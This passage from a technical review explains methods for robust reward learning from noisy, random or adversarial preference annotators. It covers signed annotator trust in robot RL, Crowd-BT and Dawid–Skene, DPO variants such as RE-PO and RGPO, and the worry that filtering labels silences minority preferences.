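where y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. Take a gap of 2 and a trust of zero, so that σ is 0.5. A label for A gives a gradient of −1, which raises trust, and a label for B gives +1, which lowers it. Reliable annotators mostly agree with the model's ranking, so their trust rises. Hostile annotators mostly contradict it, and their trust becomes negative.

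If an annotator answers at random, the pushes on trust cancel on average when trust is zero. If trust has drifted up to 0.5, σ is 0.73 and the average gradient is (0.73 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.46, which pushes trust back down. If trust has drifted below zero, the average gradient pushes it back up.

We can also work out where trust settles if the reward model stays fixed. If every gap has size 2 and the annotator contradicts the model's ranking at rate ε, the pushes balance at α_k = ln((1 − ε)/ε)/2:

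| Share of labels that contradict the model | Trust settles at |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −1.10 |

Trust in an annotator who never contradicts the model keeps growing and never settles. In real training the reward model also changes and each batch of labels is small, so Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that trust must converge to these values.

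### Making the training work

The plain version trains badly. Every annotator's trust starts at 0.01, and a label's effect on the reward model is proportional to that trust, so the reward model hardly learns at first. Later, a few odd labels from an annotator with very high trust can dominate the updates.

TTP therefore passes each trust value through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and divides the result by the largest absolute value among the annotators. Every annotator then starts with a normalised trust of 1, so the first update is ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

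Normalisation leaves random annotators with too much influence while their trust is still falling. TTP corrects this by weighting each person's labels in the reward loss by the size of their trust relative to the average. If the tanh values are 0.8 for two reliable annotators, −0.8 for a hostile one and 0.2 for a random one, the random annotator's normalised trust is 0.25 and their weight is a quarter of the others'. When the predicted gap is near zero, their labels therefore have a sixteenth of the influence of a reliable person's. The hostile annotator's labels keep their full influence, but TTP reverses them.

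The program also treats trust as fixed when it updates the reward model, and treats the predicted rewards as fixed when it updates trust. Otherwise, it could lower the reward loss simply by changing the trust weights.

On Walker, with two reliable, two random and one hostile annotator, the full method held a return of about 950 from 300,000 steps on. Without the weights, its return levelled off at about 550 because the two random annotators still had as much influence as the reliable ones.

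### Two rewards that fit equally well

The formula depends only on α_k·ΔR, the product of an annotator's trust value and the difference in predicted reward. Reversing the sign of every predicted reward and every trust value leaves all the products unchanged, so both versions fit the labels equally well, however many labels are collected. For example, the robot could earn reward for walking, with three of the four annotators reliable, or for falling over, with the same three hostile.

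*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already noted this ambiguity for ranking a fixed list of items, where the wrong sign turns the list upside down. In reinforcement learning, the wrong sign would lead the agent to learn the opposite of the task.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward and the normalised trust values, except for the sign and a constant added to all rewards. The proof assumes that the comparisons link all the segments together and that the annotators share some comparisons, directly or through a chain of other annotators. The theorem doesn't apply to their experiments, because no two annotators label the same pair. The annotators are connected only because their labels all train the same reward model.

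TTP fixes the sign through its initialization. The last layer of the reward model starts at zero, so every predicted gap ΔR is zero. The trust gradient contains ΔR as a factor, so trust can't change yet. The reward model does change, and every annotator's labels influence it equally. With three reliable annotators and one hostile one, the net update is towards the true reward. As the predicted gaps grow, the reliable annotators' trust stays high, while the hostile one's falls below zero.

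This amounts to a vote at the start of training, and it gives the right result if reliable annotators outnumber hostile ones, which Hosseini and colleagues call the reliable-majority condition. Random annotators don't affect the result because their pushes cancel out, so in a group of five, two reliable people can outvote one hostile person if the other two label at random. If the program draws its batches from the pooled labels, people who label more get more votes, and one very productive hostile annotator could outvote several reliable ones.

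### When the vote comes out right

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known reward and no robot. Four annotators each labelled 256 pairs, with answers sampled from the formula above. By that formula, even a reliable annotator picked the worse option roughly 28% of the time, mostly on close pairs. The table shows how often the learned reward had the right sign in 200 runs:

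| Annotators | Reward model starts at zero | Large random starting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

The next test covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten annotators. Starting from zero, the method found the right sign about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered hostile ones, and about half the time when the two groups were equal. When hostile annotators outnumbered reliable ones, it learned the reversed reward. One annotator switching from reliable to hostile can therefore be enough to reverse what the method learns.

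The starting reward needn't be exactly zero. With three reliable annotators and a hostile one, the method still got the sign right in 98.5% of runs when the starting gaps were about 0.5, roughly what an ordinary untrained network produces. It usually failed when the gaps were about 1.4, the "large" start in the table.

Hosseini and colleagues explain that with a large start, trust goes to whoever happens to agree with an arbitrary ranking. That alone should give the right sign about half the time, yet the success rate was only 18% with three reliable annotators and one random one. The normalisation probably adds a bias, because dividing by a largest trust of 0.01 makes the first trust updates about 100 times larger. With the published settings, gaps of 1.4 and a starting reward unrelated to the labels, the first update would take everyone's trust from 0.01 to about −0.03. The reward model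 would then treat all four people as hostile and learn the reverse of what most of them say. This also fits the 62.5% success rate with three hostile annotators. With gaps of 0.5, the same update would leave trust at about 0.003, still positive. Starting trust at 0.5 might therefore make the method less fragile, but nobody has tested this.

For the same reason, combining TTP with RIME's warm start, which can produce large predicted gaps, would need care.

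Milder hostility causes less trouble. When the hostile annotator's preferences were reversed but weaker, the method always correctly gave that person a negative trust, but one smaller in magnitude. When the annotator reversed their answers at random half the time, trust settled near zero, which is sensible because such labels contain no information about the reward.

### Results on robot tasks

Hosseini and colleagues added TTP to PEBBLE and compared it with plain PEBBLE, RIME and MCP, the method that mixes comparisons. They ran each method ten times. Three of the four simulated annotators were reliable and one was hostile.

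On Sweep Into, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often, while PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. An agent trained on the true reward reached 100%. On Cheetah, TTP's return was about 800, close to that of an agent trained on the true reward. RIME did best of the other three methods, with a return of at most 570. TTP also kept a high success rate on a door-opening task, where PEBBLE's fell sharply.

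Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP weren't designed for this case. Neither method uses the annotator's identity, so neither can detect that one person's answers are reversed. However, the pooled labels may be similar to those in Cheng and colleagues' own tests of RIME. If a hostile annotator labels a random quarter of the comparisons and the others make few mistakes, about 25% of the labels are wrong and the errors are random, much as in those tests. RIME averaged 52% on Sweep Into there, not far from its result here. TTP's lead therefore seems to come from using annotator identity rather than from an unusual failure of RIME.

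When a random annotator replaced the hostile one, every method learned and the gaps between them shrank. On Sweep Into, TTP started more slowly than RIME but finished ahead. On Cheetah, TTP led only in the second half of training. The gaps may have shrunk because handling a random annotator perfectly helps less. As the first table in this section shows, it makes 1,000 labels worth 750 correct ones instead of 560, whereas handling a hostile annotator perfectly makes them worth 1,000 instead of 250.

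### How many labels it takes

Hosseini and colleagues also trained TTP on Walker with five annotators and between 500 and 5,000 labels, using five runs per setting. With at least four reliable annotators and no hostile ones, returns were already fairly high at 500 labels and mostly stopped improving at 2,000 to 3,000. With two reliable and three random annotators, the method needed 3,000 to 5,000 labels to do well. When hostile annotators dominated, extra labels didn't improve returns as much.

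A hostile annotator can be more useful than a random one. With 500 labels, two reliable annotators and three random ones led to a return of 263. Replacing one random annotator with a hostile one raised the return to 533. If each annotator gives 100 labels, this replacement increases the number of informative labels from 200 to 300.

That example had the largest gain of four such pairs of settings. At 500 labels, the average gain was 98 across all four pairs but only about 41 across the other three, and one pair showed no gain. The average gain fell to 36 at 1,000 labels and had disappeared by 3,000. With five runs per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

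### Earlier ways of rating annotators

The idea of estimating people's reliability without knowing the right answers is much older than preference-based reinforcement learning. Dawid and Skene (1979) did this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for the people who fill in patients' medical records. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each person's error rates from that guess, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

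Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty score for each image and a positive or negative skill score for each labeller. Their model detects labellers who consistently give the opposite answer and reverses their labels. It starts by assuming that most labellers are honest.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought the approach to comparisons with a model called Crowd-BT. It gives each annotator a probability q of reporting the true preference:

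P_k(A ≻ B) = q·σ(ΔR) + (1 − q)·σ(−ΔR)

A reliable annotator has a q near 1, a random one near 0.5 and a hostile one near 0. For people in between, Crowd-BT's formula differs from TTP's. An annotator with q = 0.75 never agrees with the model more than 75% of the time, however obvious the difference between the segments. With a trust of 0.5 in TTP's formula, agreement rises to 95% at a gap of 6. Crowd-BT therefore better describes someone who makes mistakes at random, and TTP better describes someone who struggles only with close pairs.

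Hosseini and colleagues tested the q formula, which they call Dawid–Skene, with the same reward network as TTP. On Walker, with two reliable, two random and one hostile annotator, Dawid–Skene's return was near 400 after 200,000 steps, while TTP's was above 800. Dawid–Skene later levelled off at about 850, compared with TTP's 950, then fell to roughly 700 near the end of training. Both formulas can describe these three kinds of annotator exactly, so the difference must come from how they train. TTP's extra weights may be responsible, since TTP without them reached only about 550, well below Dawid–Skene. A fairer test would give both models similar weights and cover more than one task and one mixture of annotators.

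Crowd-BT can also avoid the sign problem if each person's starting q is set from comparisons with known answers. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who were right only a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ranked 11% of pairs correctly when it began by treating every annotator as reliable, and 90% when they set each person's starting q from five comparisons with known answers.

A simpler way for TTP to use checked comparisons would be to train as usual and then test whether the reward or its reverse agrees with more of them. If the correct version ranks 80% of pairs correctly, five checked comparisons would identify it 94% of the time. This would remove the need for a reliable majority with very little extra checking. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside checks to future work.

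These earlier ranking models score a fixed list of items, so they can't rate behaviour that the agent hasn't shown yet. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It uses the same signed formula as TTP, giving each person a competence between −1 and 1, and reports good results even with many random or hostile annotators.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do train agents, but they ask everyone in a group to label every comparison. Their method infers each annotator's reliability from patterns of agreement. If people err independently, two accurate annotators agree often, while a careless one agrees with the others only slightly more often than chance. In simulated groups of 7 to 15 people, the combined labels usually had fewer errors than a majority vote when the members' error rates varied widely. Groups of this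 size need 7 to 15 labels per comparison, whereas TTP needs only one.

### How far this carries over to real annotators

All of TTP's tests use simulated annotators, and on the robot tasks each one is fully reliable, fully random or fully hostile. Real people seem to differ more by degree. Chhan and colleagues cite an earlier study of human comparisons in which individual error rates ranged from 12% to 37%, so nobody was hostile or close to random. *RE-PO* (2025), a method for language models, estimated the reliability of 227 real annotators and found that most were highly reliable and a smaller group was much less so.

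Trust values could still help with such people. By the (1 − 2ε)² estimate, one label from the most accurate person in that range is worth more than eight from the least accurate. But the robot tests don't show how well TTP tells such people apart, and the gain may be modest. When Chen and colleagues had 624 real annotators compare the reading difficulty of texts, modelling each person's quality raised the share of correctly ranked pairs only from about 68% to 70%.

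Estimating trust also takes a fair number of labels per person. Even with a perfect reward model to check against, it takes about 25 labels to distinguish an annotator with a 30% error rate from one who answers at random, at two standard errors. In the reading test, people gave about 20 labels each. Estimating trust per person also requires a record of who gave each label, so it can't be done on datasets without annotator identities, and errors arise if several people share an account.

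A single trust value can't describe someone who is reliable about some behaviour and wrong about the rest. An annotator who always misjudges leaning forward, for example, would keep a high trust value if few of their comparisons involved leaning. A saboteur could exploit this by answering honestly except on the comparisons that matter most. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets an annotator's reliability depend on the context, but this requires enough labels from each person in each kind of situation. Negative trust also works only if everyone is judging by the same goal, because it would reverse the answers of someone who wants something different.

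A per-person trust value and RIME's thresholds deal with different errors, so a program could use both. It could first reverse the labels of anyone with clearly negative trust, then filter out the remaining mistaken labels one by one. Nobody has tested this combination. The order would matter because running the filter first would discard many of a hostile annotator's labels, including some that show the person is hostile.

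## Do the same rules work for language models?

Developers also train language models on comparisons. The annotator reads a prompt and two responses, and the label records which response is better. Many recent methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than a frozen copy of the starting model:

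reward = β ln( π(response) / π_ref(response) )

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, as before. The language model that learns from the labels therefore also makes the predictions used to check them.

### What changes with text

Preference labels for language models usually come from a finished dataset with thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons. There are no query sessions, so distribution shift matters less, and RIME's extra tolerance for unfamiliar behaviour is mostly unnecessary.

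The scale of the predictions still changes. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the gaps grow as training sharpens the model, so a fixed cut-off flags more and more labels. The gaps also depend on β. At β = 0.01, the value they use in their experiments, RIME would flip a label only if the log-ratios of the two responses differed by about 690. A threshold copied from a robot task would mean something quite different here, so Luo and colleagues measure gaps in standard deviations instead.

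With language models, there is also often no true reward to check a filter against. Yeh and Li (2025, *Clean First, Align Later*) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, but couldn't measure how many wrong labels each one caught. Instead, they trained language models on the cleaned data and had other AI models score the answers.

The best method in Yeh and Li's main tests removed a comparison if more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response higher. They also tried both removing suspect comparisons and flipping their labels, with five ways of finding them, and removing gave the higher average score in 16 of 20 cases. On one safety dataset, flipping the labels flagged by the six-model majority rule cut the score from 6.3 to 3.2, while removing those comparisons raised it to 8.5. Flipping a label can't fix a bad prompt, and many of the 50 flagged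 comparisons that Yeh and Li read from another dataset had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data.

### One error rate or many

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for a single known error rate, ε. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push of every label, or 0.75 when ε = 0.3. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.88, correct labels push with 0.87 and wrong ones push with 1.63 in the opposite direction. The average is 0.7 × 0.87 − 0.3 × 1.63 = 0.12, the same as the push of an error-free label without the correction. The method corrects for errors on average across the dataset but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

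Newer methods let the error rate vary. If p is the model's probability for a label and ε is the chance that someone or something reversed it, training with Crowd-BT's formula gives

push = (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / ( (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) )

The gradient from a label with p = 0.12 has a magnitude of 0.88 if ε is zero, 0.43 if ε is 0.1 and 0.12 if ε is 0.3. The label has no effect at ε = 0.5, and at ε = 0.8 its gradient points the other way with a magnitude of 0.09.

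*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates ε separately for each comparison, using a logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, how likely the model is to write them, and their rewards. The method has no cut-off. It weights a comparison when ε is below one half and corrects it when ε is above that.

They tested it with simulated errors that depended on the content of the pair. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, with 40% of the labels reversed, a small model ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 54% for the best rival. The lead was smaller for the model's written answers, which beat the starting model's answers 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best rival. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead in win rate was larger, at 69% to 56%.

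The simulation suited the method because it generated errors with the same kind of logistic formula that the method fits. Xu and colleagues restricted the method to length features to make the test harder, but length was apparently enough, since the predicted flip probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the true ones. Without added errors, the small model's win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, and plain DPO's was 67.0%.

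Like RIME, their method needs a warm start. On a second dataset, training the error model before alternating between the two models raised ranking accuracy from 77–85% to at least 97%.

### Estimating people and labels together

*RE-PO* gives each annotator a reliability η, which is 1 − ε in the formula above. It alternates between two steps:

1. For each label, it applies Bayes' rule to the model's prediction and the annotator's reliability to get the chance that the label is correct. It uses that chance as a weight on the label and gives the remaining weight to the reversed label.
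2. It moves the annotator's reliability towards the average of those chances.

In *RE-PO*, a label's net effect on training has the same sign as 2η − 1, where η is the annotator's reliability. For most people, η is above one half, so the method reduces the weight of an unlikely label but never reverses its effect. *RE-PO* nevertheless describes training as reversing direction on labels that are probably wrong. That happens only for annotators whose reliability is below one half, as with signed trust.

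On MultiPref, a dataset that records who gave each label, *RE-PO* raised one model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. The score is the share of answers that an AI judge prefers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The starting reliability matters about as much as a threshold would. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, plain DPO scored 28.5%, while *RE-PO* scored 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9 and about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

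*RE-PO* did less well in an outside test. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared its own method with five others, including *RE-PO*, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. *RE-PO*'s answers beat plain DPO's 49.2% of the time, so it was no improvement on average. At least one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, doesn't identify annotators, so *RE-PO* can estimate only a single overall reliability there.

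Cho and colleagues also tested *ROPO* (2024), which repeatedly removes high-loss comparisons and, of these methods, most resembles RIME's acceptance threshold. It averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback but 46.7% over all 57 combinations, with a low of 12.7%. Discarding comparisons by loss can evidently work well on one dataset and badly on another.

### Comparing annotators with one another

If several people label each comparison, a program can assess the labels without using the model's predictions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO. It uses Dawid and Skene's procedure to estimate how often each annotator answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer. It then infers the most probable true answer to each comparison and discards the comparison if that answer is "tie".

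Each remaining comparison gets a weight based on how much the reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The weight never falls below one half, so discarding comparisons is harsher than weighting them. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% under a simple vote to 29%.

RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of a model trained with DPO on MultiPref from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without RGPO's weights, the model still reached 37.5%, but without the reliability estimates it reached only 35.8%, so most of the gain came from choosing better labels. Dropping the comparisons that annotators felt least confident about gave a score of 36.1%.

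Luo and colleagues' method comes closest to a conventional threshold. Each label keeps its full weight unless the model's prediction contradicts it by more than a set number of standard deviations, 0.85 in their language-model tests. Beyond that, the weight falls as the contradiction grows, and some settings allow a full reversal of the label.

| Method | What gets its own error rate or weight | Type of rule | Main choice for the user |
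|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO (Chowdhury and colleagues) | The whole dataset | Correction | Error rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Each comparison, from its features | Weight, or correction above ε = 0.5 | Features |
| *RE-PO* | Each annotator | Weight, or correction below η = 0.5 | Starting reliability |
| RGPO (Huang and colleagues) | Each annotator and comparison | Discards ties, weights the rest | Steepness of the weights |
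| Luo and colleagues | Each comparison | Cut-off, then a weight | Cut-off in standard deviations |

### Do these methods find the wrong labels?

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well a program can tell correct labels from reversed ones when each comparison has only one label. If the two kinds are equally common, even a program that knows the true reward gap will misjudge a share 1/(1 + e^gap) of the labels, or 12% at a gap of 2, because people sometimes prefer the option with the lower reward. To classify every label in a set of 20,000 correctly, it would need gaps of about ln 20,000, or 10.

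In practice, detection is much worse. Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a set of about 20,000 and fine-tuned a language model on that set. Their method flagged 30% to 31% of the wrong labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Even so, their model's answers beat those of a model trained by plain DPO on clean labels 53% to 55% of the time.

PLC-DPO did equally well in this test, although it hardly seemed to find the wrong labels. It trains partly on each label and partly on its reverse, with the mix depending on the model's prediction. The share of its total correction that fell on wrong labels was the same as their share of the data, as would happen if it corrected labels at random. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no errors were added, so part of their benefit probably comes from gentler training. Cho and colleagues found in their own tests that PLC-DPO gave some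 indication that labels were reversed, but a better win rate is still weak evidence that a filter is removing the right labels.

### When disagreement isn't error

The main objection to all these methods is that annotators may disagree because they want different things or because the request is unclear. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per comparison. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

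Zhang and colleagues then read a sample of these disagreements and recorded their causes, often more than one for each. In MultiPref, 38% involved response length, 20% format and 20% an unclear request. One prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

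Standard reward models can't distinguish comparisons that divide people from those that people agree on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models predicted smaller reward gaps for divisive pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. PLC-DPO has a separate weight for ties, but on MultiPref that weight averaged nearly the same for divisive pairs (0.090) as for unanimous ones (0.081).

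### What a strict threshold does to a minority

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer short answers, 30% prefer detailed ones, and each comparison gets one label. The labels would look the same if everyone preferred short answers but mislabeled 30% of the comparisons. A model that matches the label frequencies gives "short" a probability of 0.7, so the KL divergence between the label and the model's prediction is 0.36 for "short" labels and 1.20 for "detailed" ones.

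If labels split 70–30 in favour of short answers, RIME's final threshold on Walker, 0.972, would keep every majority label and discard every minority one. Further training on the remaining labels pushes the probability of "short" towards 1. If it passes 0.999, RIME flips the minority's labels, so all the labels then favour short answers.

Tracking individual annotators can make this worse. If the people who like detail contradict the model on most comparisons, *RE-PO* will estimate their reliability at below one half and train against their answers. If one person in a group of equally reliable annotators disagrees with the rest, RGPO gives the comparison less weight but still uses the majority's answer as the label. Huang and colleagues write that they don't mean to impose a single correct answer, but the model trains on one answer per comparison.

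Choosing one winner can also hide other answers that people find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the responses were acceptable to at least two of the three people. One of their examples is the year of independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

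The 79% figure doesn't show that distinct groups hold distinct views, though. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each judgement had been an independent random choice with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges a similar problem. With three annotators, a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference or one person misreading the post.

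### Soft labels, several models, or asking again

A soft label records how the annotators split instead of only which response won, so a 4–1 vote becomes (0.8, 0.2). This stops the reward model from treating a disputed comparison as certain. But 0.8 could mean that everyone leans slightly towards one response or that a fifth of people strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues found that training ordinary reward models on every annotator's label didn't make the models better at identifying divisive pairs.

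Predicting a spread of rewards for each response worked better, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of annotators' scores reached 0.65. These AUROCs are high enough to justify sending some pairs for review, but not sorting them automatically. Knowing that annotators disagree also doesn't determine what the language model should do, because a model trained to maximise average reward will still tend to give everyone the majority's answer.

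Separate reward models for different groups or users would preserve more of the minority's view. In the example, a model trained only on the people who like detail would predict their labels well, and a filter could then look for labeling mistakes within that group. This requires enough labels from each group and a way to tell which group a user belongs to. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work on such models relied on simulated disagreements.

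Asking the same person again can separate random mistakes from firm views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes repeating questions at different times and varying their wording and order, then giving less weight to inconsistent annotators and reviewing inconsistent items. A program could save effort by repeating only the comparisons whose labels it would otherwise discard. An annotator who errs at random 30% of the time will correct a wrong label 70% of the time when asked again, whereas someone with a firm minority view will repeat it. Someone who has misread the instructions will also repeat their answer, so it helps to ask for a reason. If the request is unclear, annotators need a clearer prompt before anyone can tell which label is wrong.
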